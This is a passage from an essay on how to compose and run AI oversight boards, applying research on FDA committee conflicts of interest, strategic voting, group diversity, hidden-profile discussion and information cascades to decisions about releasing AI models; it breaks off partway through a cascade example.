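Comparing members within the same meeting avoids this problem. Members with any conflict were about 10% more likely than their colleagues to vote for the drug (for example, 66% instead of 60%). The link was clearest for members with ties to a competitor of the drug's maker. Lurie and colleagues suggest that ties to any drug company may reflect a favourable attitude to the industry. They found no clear effect of ties to the maker itself, but could test this in only 11 meetings.

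Conflicts of interest can change the outcome when a vote is close. In 2005, an FDA panel considered three COX-2 inhibitors, a type of painkiller. Members who had received consulting fees from at least one of the makers cast 93% of their votes in the drugs' favour, compared with 56% for members without conflicts. Without the conflicted members, the panel would have recommended taking two of the three off the market. Lurie and colleagues mention this meeting, but it fell outside the period they studied.

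A larger study, *Revisiting Financial Conflicts of Interest in FDA Advisory Committees* (Pham-Kanter, 2014), found a clearer effect of ties to a drug's maker. It examined 15,739 votes by 1,379 members between 1997 and 2011. Members with financial ties only to the maker had 1.49 times the odds of voting in its favour, compared with members who had no ties. If members without ties voted for a drug 60% of the time, members with ties only to its maker would do so about 69% of the time. For members who sat on advisory boards only for the maker, the odds were 4.97 times as high, which would raise the 60% to about 88%.

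Pham-Kanter found no significant bias among members with ties to both a drug's maker and its competitors. Similarly, an AI researcher with grants from several developers might be less biased towards any one of them than a researcher with a single funder. But a researcher with several funders could still oppose strict limits on the whole industry, and a study of votes on individual drugs might not detect that kind of bias.

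These comparisons show who votes for approval but not whether those votes are right. Companies may prefer to hire the best experts, so members with ties may also be better judges. In *Experts and Financial Ties*, Kyle and Camara used members' publications, grants and other records to estimate skill and bias separately. Members with industry ties were more likely to vote for a drug and were also more skilled. Removing the ties would only slightly change the chance of a favourable vote.

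Excluding members with conflicts can have unwanted effects too. Cooper and Golec (2019), in *Conflicts of Interest on Committees of Experts*, found that members with conflicts under the FDA's narrow definition were slightly more likely to vote for approval, while those with conflicts under a broader definition were less likely to. They also found that after an act of Congress effectively excluded members with conflicts, the average member's expertise fell sharply and votes for approval became more common. A board that excludes everyone with industry ties could therefore lose knowledge without becoming stricter.

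Canen and Iaryczower looked beyond financial ties to how much members mind approving a bad product compared with rejecting a good one. They analysed transcripts and votes from 2007 to 2020 with a model in which every member wants to avoid both mistakes but members weigh them differently. They estimated that seven of 15 committees made the correct recommendation more than 80% of the time and that four did so less than half the time.

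The four weak committees had adequate information. They scored low almost entirely because of their members' preferences, which led each committee to judge either good products or bad ones very well and the other type poorly. Members of the same committee also tended to have similar preferences on a given case, so their colleagues' votes did little to correct the imbalance. Canen and Iaryczower inferred these accuracy figures from their model and did not check them against each product's later safety record. The estimates still suggest that a board can understand its evidence well and yet make many false approvals because its members fear false refusals more.

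### Less visible ties

Adding representatives of the public may not balance members with industry ties, because companies also fund advocacy groups. FDA committees usually include one patient representative and one consumer representative. *Prevalence of ties to industry-funded organizations among patient and consumer representatives* (Kanter and Mankowitz, 2026) covers 234 meetings from 2013 to 2022. At 38% of them, at least one of these representatives was active in an advocacy group that received money from a drug company. At 11%, the group received money from the maker of the drug under review.

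Kanter and Mankowitz did not test whether this funding affected votes, and a patient group might take a company's money and still oppose its drug. But the ties often went undisclosed at the meetings. On a multi-stakeholder AI board, a member from industry and a member from civil society could similarly share a funder without their titles showing it.

Members can also have social ties that financial disclosures leave out. Hwang and Kim (2009), in *It pays to have friends*, studied the boards of large US companies. Directors are usually considered independent if they have no financial or family ties to the chief executive or the company. By this definition, 87% of the boards had an independent majority. The share fell to 62% when Hwang and Kim also excluded directors with social ties to the chief executive, such as a shared university and military service.

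Companies whose boards were independent in both senses paid their chief executives less. Pay and dismissals also depended more closely on performance. This does not prove that social ties made the other boards more lenient, because a powerful chief executive might secure both high pay and friendly directors. *External Networking*, a study in *The Journal of Finance*, found that companies with more powerful chief executives were more likely to add directors who already had ties to those executives.

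Formal rules may encourage companies to look for friendly outsiders. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act, a 2002 US law, increased the role of outside directors. *Friendly directors and the cost of regulatory compliance* (Wintoki and Xi, 2019) presents evidence that companies responded by replacing insiders with socially connected outsiders. Anthropic's rule that trustees hold no financial stake in the company could leave a similar gap, since it does not exclude friends or former collaborators. A rule that excluded them all might leave few qualified candidates in a small field like AI safety.

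One argument for a larger board is that it would be harder for a company to influence. In the model in *A Capture Theory of Committees*, a lone expert is easy to win over, so whoever appoints the committee adds members with decisive votes until influencing them becomes too expensive. The added members help even if they know nothing new. This protection is weaker if all members depend on one funder. For example, Meta is the only contributor to the trust that pays for its Oversight Board, according to Just Security's *AI Needs Accountability. We Can't Rely on Companies and Governments Alone* (2026).

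### Why members of large boards may study less

Members with no stake in the outcome may still neglect the evidence if they think their vote will make no difference. Under majority rule, a vote on a board with an odd number of members is decisive only when the others split evenly. If there are 2*m* other members, all with competence *p* and independent errors, the chance of an even split is

C(2*m*, *m*) × *p*ᵐ × (1 − *p*)ᵐ

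On a board of five, each member has four colleagues, who can split two against two in six ways. At a competence of 0.7, the chance of an even split is 6 × 0.7² × 0.3², or about 26%. That chance falls to 3.1% on a board of 21 and 0.4% on a board of 41.

A larger board can give each member less reason to read the file. Suppose a member who reads it has a 70% chance of voting correctly, and one who doesn't has a 50% chance. Reading takes two hours, and each member would give up 100 hours of their own time to turn a wrong decision into a right one. On a board of five where the other four read the file, they split evenly 26.5% of the time, so a fifth reader raises the board's accuracy by 5.3 percentage points (0.2 × 26.5%). That is worth 5.3 hours to the member, more than the two hours reading takes. On a board of 41 where everyone else reads the file, reading it is worth only about five minutes.

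So not everyone on the larger board will read it. As fewer members read it, each reader's vote matters more, and the number of readers settles at 11. The board's accuracy then depends on what the other 30 members do.

| Board | Members who read the file | Board's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 5 members | 5 | 83.7% |
| 41 members, the rest guess | 11 | About 76% |
| 41 members, the rest abstain | 11 | 92.2% |
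| 41 members, all read | 41 | 99.6% |

If the members who have not read the file guess how to vote, the board of 41 does worse than the board of five, even though more than twice as many of its members have read the file. If the members who have not read it abstain, the larger board does better, but it still makes far more mistakes than it would if everyone read the file.

In the version where the rest abstain, two more readers would raise accuracy by 1.6 percentage points. This is worth 1.6 hours to each of the 41 members, or about 65 hours in total, for four hours of reading. But each new reader would spend two hours reading for a personal benefit worth only 1.6 hours, so neither has enough reason to do it. Economists call this kind of information a public good, because everyone benefits from it whether or not they helped produce it.

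Persico's *Committee Design with Endogenous Information* (2004) showed that when gathering information takes effort, committee members gather too little of it. Mukhopadhaya (2003) found that a larger jury can decide worse because each juror is less inclined to pay attention. Gersbach, Mamageishvili and Tejada's *Appointed Learning for the Common Good* found that a committee must be small to have the best chance of choosing correctly, even when its designer can use payments to encourage effort.

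The voting rule also affects effort, because it changes how often a member's vote is decisive. Persico found that requiring a large majority, or unanimity, to change the status quo can be best only if each member's information is accurate enough. Suppose half of all models are acceptable and members vote on their own evidence. If each of five members judges correctly 70% of the time, a vote is decisive about 26% of the time under majority rule and 12% if approval must be unanimous. If they judge correctly 95% of the time, a vote is decisive about 1% of the time under majority rule and 41% under unanimity. Under unanimity, a member's vote matters only if everyone else approves, which is rare when members often misjudge acceptable models.

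Correlated errors can make a decisive vote more or less likely. In the common-factor model, with a competence of 0.7 and a latent correlation of 0.3, a member's vote on a board of 41 is decisive about 2.4% of the time, six times as often as with independent errors, because some cases are hard enough to divide the members. But if members are right 90% of the time after a sound laboratory report and 20% of the time after a misleading one, the other 40 members will almost never split evenly, so a single vote will almost never be decisive.

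Duty and reputation also motivate members to work. An expert may not want to look ignorant in front of colleagues, especially if members have to explain their votes, as they do on FDA committees. A member who finds a flaw in a safety test can also tell the other 40 and influence their votes, so the 0.4% figure may greatly understate the value of reading the file.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that members of large, anonymous bodies may feel less responsible and try less hard, although adding members could also motivate them. Members who expect a colleague to find and report any flaw may leave the search to that colleague. *Committee Design in the Presence of Communication* (Gerardi and Yariv, 2004) finds that even when members can communicate, the groups that decide best are limited in size if gathering information takes effort or money. Boards could reduce the problem by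 making particular members responsible for particular parts of the file.

### Voting against one's own evidence

Austen-Smith and Banks pointed out in 1996 that diligent members who all want the correct decision can still have a reason to vote against their own evidence. They assumed that each member thinks only about the situation in which her vote is decisive, since it makes no difference otherwise.

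A hypothetical board of three reviews models and decides by majority. Half of the models are dangerous, and each member examines them separately. A member finds a warning sign in 60% of dangerous models and 10% of acceptable ones. These rates come from a housing tax example in *Aggregation of Antagonistic Contingent Preferences* (Deng, Tao and Wang, 2024).

Ana finds no warning sign. On her evidence alone, the model has a 31% chance of being dangerous, since 0.4/(0.4 + 0.9) = 0.31. If she considers both errors equally bad, she would approve the model.

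Her vote matters, however, only if Ben and Carla disagree, which means that one of them has found a warning sign. They disagree about 48% of dangerous models (2 × 0.6 × 0.4) and 18% of acceptable ones (2 × 0.1 × 0.9). Combining this with Ana's own result gives

(0.48 × 0.4) / (0.48 × 0.4 + 0.18 × 0.9) = 0.54

If Ana's vote is decisive, the model is more likely dangerous than not, so she should vote to refuse it. If she always votes to refuse while Ben and Carla follow their evidence, the board's accuracy rises from 81.0% to 82.5%.

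If all three members reason like this, they refuse every model and are right only half the time. But each member's argument for ignoring their own evidence holds only if the other two vote on theirs.

A suitable voting rule can remove the conflict. If approval needs all three votes, Ana's vote changes the outcome only when Ben and Carla have both found nothing. She should then approve if she has also found nothing and refuse if she has found a warning sign. Everyone can vote on their own evidence, and the board is right just over 83% of the time.

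With other kinds of evidence, strategic jurors can convict more innocent people when a conviction must be unanimous than when a majority is enough, as Feddersen and Pesendorfer showed in 1998. Similarly, requiring unanimous approval from an AI board could lead to more false approvals.

An example board has five members, each with evidence that is right 70% of the time for both dangerous and acceptable models. Half of the models are acceptable, and approval needs all five votes. If everyone votes on their own evidence, the board approves only 0.2% of dangerous models, but also only 17% of acceptable ones.

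A member whose evidence suggests that the model is dangerous has a decisive vote only if the other four approve. If those four voted according to their evidence, their four favourable results outweigh her unfavourable one, and the model has a 93% chance of being acceptable. She therefore has a reason to approve it, and so does any other member with unfavourable evidence.

When approval must be unanimous, members with unfavourable evidence approve 58% of the time in equilibrium, where no member can improve the board's decision by changing only their own behaviour. The board then approves 18% of dangerous models and refuses 49% of acceptable ones. Under majority rule, both figures would be 16%. A board of 41 members would approve 22% of dangerous models under unanimity and 0.4% under majority rule.

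These results depend on members keeping their evidence to themselves. If the five members have the same aims and share their evidence before voting, they can all vote for whatever the combined evidence supports, and they will be right 83.7% of the time under either rule. Members with different aims may withhold evidence. A member who fears false approvals much more than her colleagues do might hide a reassuring result because she expects them to give it too much weight.

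Experiments support part of the theory. In a study published in 2000, Guarnaschelli, McKelvey and Palfrey tested groups of three and six on a jury-like task. When conviction required a unanimous vote, many participants voted for the equivalent of conviction even though their own information pointed to innocence, as the theory predicts. But the unanimity rule produced fewer wrongful convictions than majority rule, which contradicts Feddersen and Pesendorfer's prediction about group decisions.

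In experiments that Goeree and Yariv published in 2011, different voting rules led to different outcomes when participants could not talk. Allowing them to talk reduced these differences and improved the decisions, even in groups with conflicting interests. Participants usually revealed their private information truthfully. They had less to gain from concealing it than a developer's representative might, so members of an AI board may be less open.

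Members of a real board may also vote sincerely because they value honesty or find the strategic calculation too difficult, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out. If they must give reasons in public, a vote against their own evidence would be awkward to defend. Strategic voting therefore seems most likely when members vote secretly and have not discussed what they know.

### Delegates with opposed interests

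A multi-stakeholder board may include people who favour opposite decisions. Whether their biases cancel depends on how far they still respond to evidence.

Suppose an industry delegate approves 90% of acceptable models but refuses only 50% of dangerous ones, while a civil society delegate approves 50% of acceptable models and refuses 90% of dangerous ones. A neutral member judges each type correctly 70% of the time. The table shows how well five-member boards would decide by majority vote if members' errors were independent within each type of model.

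| Members | Acceptable models approved | Dangerous models refused |
|---|---|---|
| Five neutral | 84% | 84% |
| Two industry, two civil society, one neutral | 86% | 86% |
| Four industry, one neutral | 98% | 58% |
| Two who always approve, two who always refuse, one neutral | 70% | 70% |

The balanced board does slightly better than the neutral one, because its opposite biases cancel and its delegates still use what they learn. If its delegates each vote the same way whatever the evidence, their biases still cancel, but the neutral member effectively decides alone for all five. A board with four industry delegates approves 42% of dangerous models.

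Equal numbers of delegates from each interest group help only if the delegates can change their minds. A delegate whose organisation dictates every vote, or who would lose the seat by disagreeing with it, adds nothing to a factual decision. Delegates may also trade votes. Industry delegates, for example, could accept a stricter rule on incident reports in return for votes to release a model. This could be a reasonable compromise about acceptable risk, but it would not help the board judge more accurately whether the model exceeds the limit.

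Sharing information is hardest when whatever benefits one side harms the other. In the housing-tax example, nobody knows whether the tax would raise or lower rents. Landlords want the tax only if it raises rents, and tenants want it only if it lowers them. The smaller group therefore gains if the larger one misjudges the tax's effect.

Deng and colleagues proved that majority voting then reliably produces what an informed majority would want only if the larger group exceeds a certain share of the voters. Another procedure can sometimes lower the required share. But under fairly mild assumptions, no voting procedure works when the two groups are nearly equal in size. Their model allows the members of each group to coordinate their votes, as delegates from the same industry easily could.

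The industry and civil society delegates in the table are less opposed than this, because both would prefer to refuse a model they knew to be dangerous. Rival developers on a standards body could be more like the landlords and tenants. If a proposed test would make one company's models look safer than another's, but nobody knows which company it would favour, each company has a reason to find out and conceal the answer.

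Opposed interests can also make members work harder. In *Heterogeneity and Unanimity*, Zhao (2018) found that under a fixed voting rule, a more polarised committee acquires more information. In Zhao's model, the best committee for its designer uses a unanimous rule and has one moderately biased member who effectively decides. The others have interests strongly opposed to that member's and provide information.

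An AI board could borrow from this design by asking a strong critic of a release to investigate the model before a more moderate member decides. The critic would have a reason to look for dangers that a neutral colleague might miss, but also a reason to leave out reassuring results. If the developer's supporters could see the same test records, they could point out any omissions.

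## Which kinds of diversity help?

Board members can differ in their interests, evidence, methods, professions and demographic backgrounds. Members with opposed interests can balance one another's biases. More generally, a difference improves a board's factual judgement if it leads members to make different mistakes without making them much less accurate. Differences visible on a membership list, such as job titles, don't always have this effect.

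### Why disagreement can improve an average

Suppose a model can break into 30 of 100 test networks, and the members of two boards estimate the number before seeing the result. The first board's members estimate 10, 20 and 60. Each is off by at least 10, but their estimates average exactly 30. The second board's members estimate 10, 12 and 14. Their individual errors are smaller on average (18 rather than 20), but all three estimates are too low, so the board's average of 12 is too low by 18.

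An identity that Krogh and Vedelsby published in the mid-1990s, in work on combining machine learning models, explains the difference:

squared error of the group's average = members' average squared error − spread

The spread is the average squared distance between the members' estimates and the group's average.

| Estimates | Members' average squared error | Spread | Squared error of the group's average |
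|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 20, 60 | 466.7 | 466.7 | 0 |
| 10, 12, 14 | 326.7 | 2.7 | 324 |

*Generalized Ambiguity Decomposition for Understanding Ensemble Diversity* (2013) gives a short proof that the members' average squared error equals the group's squared error plus the spread, which is the members' average squared distance from the group's average. Each member's error is the group's error plus the member's distance from the group's average. Squaring this sum gives the group's squared error, the member's squared distance, and twice the product of the group's error and the member's distance. The last term averages to zero across members because distances above and below the group's average cancel out.

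The identity also holds for probabilities. *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (2026) applies it to AI models that forecast yes-or-no questions, counting the outcome as 1 or 0. The average forecast is more accurate than the average forecaster by exactly the amount that the forecasters disagree.

A board can calculate its spread before anyone knows the right answer, because the spread doesn't depend on the true value, as *Bias-Variance Decompositions for Margin Losses* (2022) notes. But the members' average error does depend on the true value, so a board that sees wide disagreement can't tell whether it has the first board's good luck or just some bad estimates.

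The identity also does not carry over to majority votes. If a board of five votes four to one for the right answer and one of the four changes sides, the members disagree more but the decision is no better.

### When a less accurate newcomer helps

Adding people who disagree can make an average worse. Suppose the true value is 30, three members estimate 28, 30 and 32, and a fourth joins and estimates 70. The variance of the estimates rises from 2.7 to 302, but the members' average squared error rises even more, so the group's average gets worse, moving from 30 to 40. *A Survey on Epistemic (Model) Uncertainty in Supervised Learning* (2021) similarly warns that making a set of machine learning models more diverse may also make the individual models less accurate.

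Whether a newcomer helps depends on how large her errors are and how closely they follow everyone else's. Suppose the average of *n* members has a mean squared error of *V*, the newcomer has a mean squared error of *T*, and *C* is the mean product of her error and the group's. Adding her estimate makes the average more accurate if

*T* + 2*nC* < (2*n* + 1)*V*

For example, a board might have four members who are each typically off by 4 networks, with a correlation of 0.6 between any two members' errors. The table shows how different newcomers would affect the board's average, if nobody's estimates are too high or too low overall.

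| Newcomer's typical error | Correlation with colleagues' errors | Typical error of the board's average |
|---|---|---|
| No newcomer | – | 3.35 |
| 4 | 0.6 | 3.30 |
| 6 | 0.6 | 3.64 |
| 6 | 0 | 2.93 |
| 12 | 0 | 3.60 |

A new member who is as accurate as the existing ones barely helps if she tends to make the same mistakes. In this example, a newcomer who is off by 6 makes the average worse if her errors resemble her colleagues', but clearly better if they are independent. With independent errors, she could be off by as much as 10 and still help. A board whose members' errors are closely correlated can therefore benefit from adding someone less accurate but more independent, as long as she isn't too inaccurate.

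### Hong and Page's problem-solvers

When people search for a solution together, one can sometimes carry on from where another got stuck. Page argues in *Making the Difference* that diverse groups solve problems well because their members' tools combine in this way, which he calls superadditivity.

Hong and Page (2004), in *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers*, tested the idea in a simulation. They arranged 2,000 points in a circle and gave each a random value between 0 and 100. Simulated problem-solvers then searched for high values, each following a rule made of three different numbers from 1 to 12. A problem-solver with the rule (1, 4, 11) looked 1 step ahead and moved there if the value was higher, then did the same for 4 and 11 steps, and started again with 1. It stopped when none of the three numbers led to a higher value. In a group,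 each problem-solver started where the previous one had stopped, and the search ended when none of them could find a higher value.

Hong and Page compared the ten problem-solvers who did best alone with ten chosen at random. As a group, the best ten reached an average value of 92.56, and the random ten reached 94.53. The random group did better even though its members were weaker individually, averaging 85.6 alone in one typical run, compared with 87.1 for the best ten. The best problem-solvers had similar rules, so they tended to get stuck at the same points. The random group's lead grew when the rules could use numbers up to 20, and shrank when each group had 20 members instead of ten.

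Hong and Page also proved that, if the pool of problem-solvers is big enough, a random group of some size will outperform an equally large group of the best individuals. The theorem assumes that everyone ranks the solutions in the same way and that nobody ever moves to a worse one. It also assumes that no single problem-solver always finds the best solution, that for any other solution at least one of them can find an improvement, and that there is a unique best problem-solver.

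### Thompson's criticism and the replies

The mathematician Abigail Thompson, in *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014), argued that the theorem does little more than restate its assumptions. In her illustration, each roll of a die selects one of six problem-solvers. Fifty rolls will almost certainly select all six at least once, and together they always find the best solution. But the 50 best performers from 10,000 rolls will almost certainly be copies of the same problem-solver, who sometimes gets stuck, and the copies all get stuck in the same place. A real employer doesn't choose among thousands of copies of six applicants, so Thompson concluded that the theorem has no implications for hiring. She also found that it needs an extra condition, that no two solutions have the same value.

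The simulation does not depend on copies, and Thompson reproduced its result. But she thought the random group won because it was random, not because it was diverse, since random choices are known to improve many algorithms. To check, she built groups with the highest possible diversity on Hong and Page's measure. All of them did worse than the median of 200 random groups.

Kuehn replied in *Diversity, Ability, and Democracy* (2017) that Thompson's mathematical objections were incorrect, misleading or irrelevant to the theorem's validity, although he found her point about randomness valuable. Singer answered that point in 2019 by questioning how Hong and Page measure diversity. They count the positions in which two rules differ, so (1, 2, 3) and (3, 1, 2) get the highest possible score even though they contain the same numbers. Singer proposed measuring coverage instead, which is how many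 of the available numbers appear in the group's rules. *Diversity, Ability, and Expertise in Epistemic Communities* (Grim, Singer and colleagues, 2019) found that groups designed for maximum coverage did significantly better than random ones. This is good evidence that variety explains the simulation's result, if variety means having more ways to continue the search.

Grim and colleagues also repeated the original comparison with groups of nine, and the random group won in 97.6% of 1,000 runs. But they showed that the "best" problem-solvers in this simulation are not experts in the usual sense. The top performers were mostly lucky, because the values are completely random and a rule that works well on one circle is no more likely than any other to work well on the next.

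To model expertise, Grim and colleagues made neighbouring points have more similar values by assigning random values to only some of the points and drawing straight lines between them. Rules that did well on one such circle also tended to do well on others. Once the random points were more than about four steps apart on average, groups of the best performers beat random groups, but by a small margin. At an average spacing of six steps, the best group scored 0.760 and the random group 0.756.

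The random groups again outperformed the groups of best performers when the rules could use a wider range of numbers. They also did better when all members searched at once from the same point instead of taking turns. The best performers were more useful in smaller groups, and variety in larger ones. Groups that mixed random members with the best performers did better in many respects than groups with only one kind.

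For an AI board, the choice between ability and diversity depends partly on whether people who judged last year's models well will also judge next year's well. If they will, it makes sense to choose members by their record, especially for a small committee, but if AI changes so fast that past success is mostly luck, a variety of approaches is worth more. The simulations cannot show which is closer to the truth. Romaniega argues in *Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem* (2023) that ability can beat diversity even in a fair comparison. Reijula and Kuorikoski conclude in *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving* that diversity may sometimes beat ability, but that the models do not reliably show when.

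### Finding dangers and voting on releases

Hong and Page's theorem cannot apply to a vote between approving and refusing a model. Duijf cites a proof of this in *Diversity and expertise in binary classification problems*. The theorem assumes that every problem-solver sometimes fails to find the right answer. With only two options, a problem-solver who sometimes fails must stay at the wrong option when starting there. All of them would therefore stay at the wrong option, which contradicts another of the theorem's assumptions, that somebody can always improve on a wrong answer.

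The theorem and simulation are more relevant to tasks with many possible answers, such as thinking of ways a model could cause harm or designing a test that would reveal them. On these tasks, one good idea is enough if the other members recognise it, but they may not if their interests differ. *Can scientific communities profit from evaluative diversity* (2025) points out that models of collective problem-solving in science assume that people with the same evidence agree on how good each approach is. But a developer's delegate and a critic of the company may disagree about whether a newly suggested danger is worth testing for.

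In Duijf's model of yes-or-no decisions, members get their evidence from sources such as tests or newspapers. Each source indicates the correct answer with a certain probability, independently of the other sources. Each member consults several sources and believes what most of them indicate.

Suppose each member of a five-person board consults three sources, each of which is right 70% of the time. Each member is then right 78.4% of the time. The table shows how often the board's majority is right, depending on how many of the three sources all five members share.

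| Sources that all members share | Sources each member has alone | Majority right |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 92.9% |
| 1 | 2 | 84.0% |
| 2 | 1 | 84.2% |
| 3 | 0 | 78.4% |

Sharing a single source removes most of the benefit of having five members. When that source is wrong, each member needs both of their other sources to be right, which happens only 49% of the time. If members share two sources, both are wrong in only 9% of cases. When the two disagree, each member follows their own source, so the board does about as well as with one shared source.

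### Which differences reduce shared mistakes?

The most direct remedy for shared mistakes is to include members with separate evidence, because they can be right when the report the others rely on is wrong. This fits Broomell and Budescu's finding that experts' agreement usually depends more on how much their information overlaps than on how similarly they interpret it.

Different methods help most when they produce new evidence. A security engineer who only reads the same test results as her colleagues cannot correct a fault in those results, but if she attacks the model herself, she may find something the tests missed. She can then continue from where the others got stuck, as the agents do in Hong and Page's simulation.

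A mix of professions helps only if it brings separate evidence or methods. A lawyer and an economist who both rely on the same computer scientist to explain a model's abilities may both repeat that scientist's errors. The errors of two security engineers who run different tests may be much less correlated, even though the engineers share a profession.

Different interests can offset biases or motivate members to look for evidence, but they do not by themselves give anyone new evidence. If an industry delegate and a campaigner both trust the same faulty test, they will be wrong about the same fact, even if they want the board to make different decisions.

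The link between demographic background and independent errors is even less direct. Hong and Page call differences in characteristics such as ethnicity, cultural identity and training "identity diversity", and differences in how people approach problems "functional diversity". Their simulation covers only functional diversity. They find it plausible that race, gender, age and geography influence how people think, but caution that groups with diverse identities often have more conflict, more trouble communicating and less trust.

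Background can matter a lot on particular questions. A member who grew up speaking a language that few of a model's testers understand might notice that its safeguards fail in that language. But the same member may have no independent evidence about whether the model can break into a computer network. Asking whether a difference matters for the question at hand therefore makes more sense than giving a board one overall diversity score.

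### Evidence from working teams

Studies of real teams suggest that diversity on its own has little effect on performance. Wallrich, Opara and colleagues (2024) combined the results of many such studies in a meta-analysis, *The relationship between team diversity and team performance*. Earlier meta-analyses had found only weak overall effects, but many had not separated situations where diversity should help from those where it was more likely to hurt.

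Persuasion's *Diversity Won't Make Your Company More (Or Less) Productive* describes an analysis of hundreds of studies from around the world. The results contradict both the claim that diversity always improves a team's performance and the claim that it is inherently harmful. An organisation therefore shouldn't expect much from diversity alone, although particular differences may help or hurt on particular tasks.

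One reason for a weak overall effect could be that diversity's benefits and drawbacks partly cancel out. *It's about the process, not the product*, a meta-analysis of 406 effects from 38,304 teams, found that members of more demographically diverse teams were more likely to sort one another into social groups. This could make them less willing to listen to a colleague who knows something they don't.

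Some of the more impressive figures in favour of diversity come from a misleading comparison. A study by the company Cloverpop found that teams mixed in gender and geography, with an age gap of at least 20 years, made better decisions than individuals 87% of the time. Persuasion points out that this compares diverse teams with people working alone, not with less diverse teams. Some of the advantage may come from working in a group, since the students in Blinder and Morgan's experiment also did better in groups than alone.

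None of this research shows how accurate a diverse AI board would be. Team performance can mean many things, from sales to creativity, and a team can perform well even if its members' errors aren't independent. To test the effect on accuracy, researchers would need to give the same cases, with known answers, to boards with different mixes of members.

### What stakeholder seats can add

A multi-stakeholder board can look varied and still depend on very few sources. Suppose five members come from a developer, a university, a campaign group, a government agency and a hospital. If all of them rely on the developer's test report, the same contractor and the same well-known scientist, their situation matches the last row of the table above, and their five votes on a factual question are worth no more than one.

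Replacing one of these members with somebody who has three sources of her own would leave the majority's accuracy at 78.4%, because the other four would still vote together and outvote her. Two independent members could not outvote the remaining three either. A single independent member therefore helps on a factual vote only if she can persuade her colleagues, or if they also have some evidence of their own.

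Stakeholders are more likely to have evidence of their own about harm than about a model's technical abilities. A consumer group may hold complaints from people defrauded with the help of an AI system, and a teachers' union may know how pupils get around a chatbot's age limits. A laboratory could easily lack this information, which a board can use to identify missing tests and to better estimate how much damage a known weakness would do.

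Anyone choosing a new board member could ask candidates where they would get information about a particular AI model, and compare the answers with the sources that current members use. A candidate with a new and reasonably reliable source could improve the board's factual judgement even if she has the same job title as an existing member. Once the board has judged enough cases with known answers, it could also calculate how much worse its decisions would have been without each member. *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* assesses AI models in much the same way, and counts a model as contributing a lot of diversity if even the best team without it would be substantially worse.

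A candidate who adds no new evidence may still deserve a seat when the board sets limits on a risk, because the people who will live with that risk have a claim to help set those limits. Hospital patients, for example, may also trust a board more if one of its members represents them.

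## Does discussion correct shared mistakes or spread them?

If only one member has the evidence that matters, she can't outvote her colleagues, but discussion gives her a chance to change their minds. Discussion also makes members' final judgements more alike, so a mistake that a few members bring to a meeting may spread to the rest.

### A fact that only one member knows

Suppose a developer's policy forbids the release of a model that breaks into more than 5 of 100 test networks. All five members of the oversight board have read a laboratory's report that the model broke into 4. One member, Ana, has also heard from a technician that the testing software crashed in 50 of the 100 attempts, and that the laboratory counted every crash as a failure by the model. The model therefore succeeded in 4 of the 50 attempts that ran properly, so the best estimate of its success rate is 8%, which is over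 the limit.

If the members vote without talking, the board approves the model by four votes to one. If Ana mentions the crashes and the others believe her, the board rejects it unanimously. Without discussion, the board could reject the model only if its voting rule let Ana decide alone.

Ana might not mention the crashes, though. Suppose each member has a 30% chance of bringing up any fact they know. A fact that all five know will come up 83% of the time (1 − 0.7⁵), but Ana's will come up only 30%. On a board of 41, a fact that everyone knows is practically certain to come up, while Ana's chance of mentioning hers is still 30%, or less if she competes with 40 others for time.

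Stasser and Titus (1985), in *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*, proposed that discussion favours facts that many members know and facts that support members' existing preferences. They tested this with students in groups of four, who chose the best of three invented candidates for student president. Each candidate had four bad points, but Candidate A had eight good points and the other two had four each.

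In some groups, every student read everything. In the others, each student read only two of A's good points but all of A's bad ones, so A looked weak to everyone. Together, the four students still had all the information and could have worked out that A was best. Psychologists call this kind of task a hidden profile.

| What the students read | Preferred A before discussion | Preferred A after discussion | Groups that chose A |
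|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 67% | 85% | 83% |
| Partial information that favoured B | 25% | 20% | 24% |
| Partial information that favoured B for two students and C for the other two | 21% | 17% | 12% |

Discussion moved the fully informed students towards A and those with partial information slightly away from A, even though the researchers had warned everyone that their colleagues might have different information. After the discussion, the students with partial information remembered more of the winner's good points, most of which they had all read beforehand. They did not remember significantly more of the winner's bad points, which their colleagues could have told them about.

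The initial majority view nearly always prevailed. When three or four students in a group initially preferred the same candidate, that candidate won in 30 of 31 groups. A board that behaves like this would make the same decision by voting without discussion, but discussion may turn a 3–2 split into a 5–0 vote that looks much more convincing.

Stasser and Titus expected groups split between B and C to share more information and discover A's merits, but these groups did no better. All seven groups that chose A despite having partial information included at least two students who had preferred A from the start. Disagreement may therefore help little if no member supports the right answer.

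The students had to hand in their descriptions before the discussion and rely on memory, whereas board members can bring their files. The task also had no strictly correct answer, because A was best only on the information the group had between them. In *Information pooling*, Winquist and Larson (1998) asked groups of three a question that did have a correct answer, which was which of two professors had been nominated for a teaching award. Their groups also talked more about shared than unshared information, but only the amount of unshared information they discussed affected the quality of their decisions.

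Lu, Yuan and McLeod's 2012 meta-analysis combined 65 hidden-profile studies of more than 3,000 groups. Groups with a hidden profile were eight times less likely to find the best option than groups whose members all had the full information. Groups did better when they mentioned a larger share of the facts that only one member knew. Even groups that share every fact can choose wrongly, because people tend to find new information less convincing if it contradicts their first choice.

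Real committees can also dwell on one widely known fact. In April 2026, the FDA, the US drug regulator, asked an advisory committee whether a breast cancer drug had shown a clinically meaningful benefit in patients who switched to it early. The committee voted 6–3 against the drug. In *First FDA ODAC meeting without Pazdur highlights conceptual challenges with trial*, McKenzie quotes a former FDA official who thought that members had become "really fixated" on whether patients lived longer, a question the trial was not designed to settle. The official would have voted for the drug, so her account is not neutral.

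### How a cascade starts

Members who speak in turn can all make the same mistake even if each has separate evidence and wants the board to be right. Economists call this an information cascade, which Banerjee and, separately, Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch described in 1992.

Suppose half of all models are dangerous, including the one a board is reviewing. Each board member has private evidence that is right 70% of the time, and the members announce their votes one by one without giving reasons.

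1. Ana's evidence wrongly suggests that the model is acceptable, so she votes to approve it.
2. Ben's evidence is also wrong, and he votes to approve.
3. Carla's evidence correctly suggests that the model is dangerous. But she can tell from the first two votes that Ana and Ben both had favourable evidence. Two favourable results against one unfavourable result give a 70% chance that the model is acceptable, so she approves it too.
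4. Dev knows that Carla would have approved whatever her evidence was, so he learns nothing from her vote. He is in the same position as she was, and he also approves.

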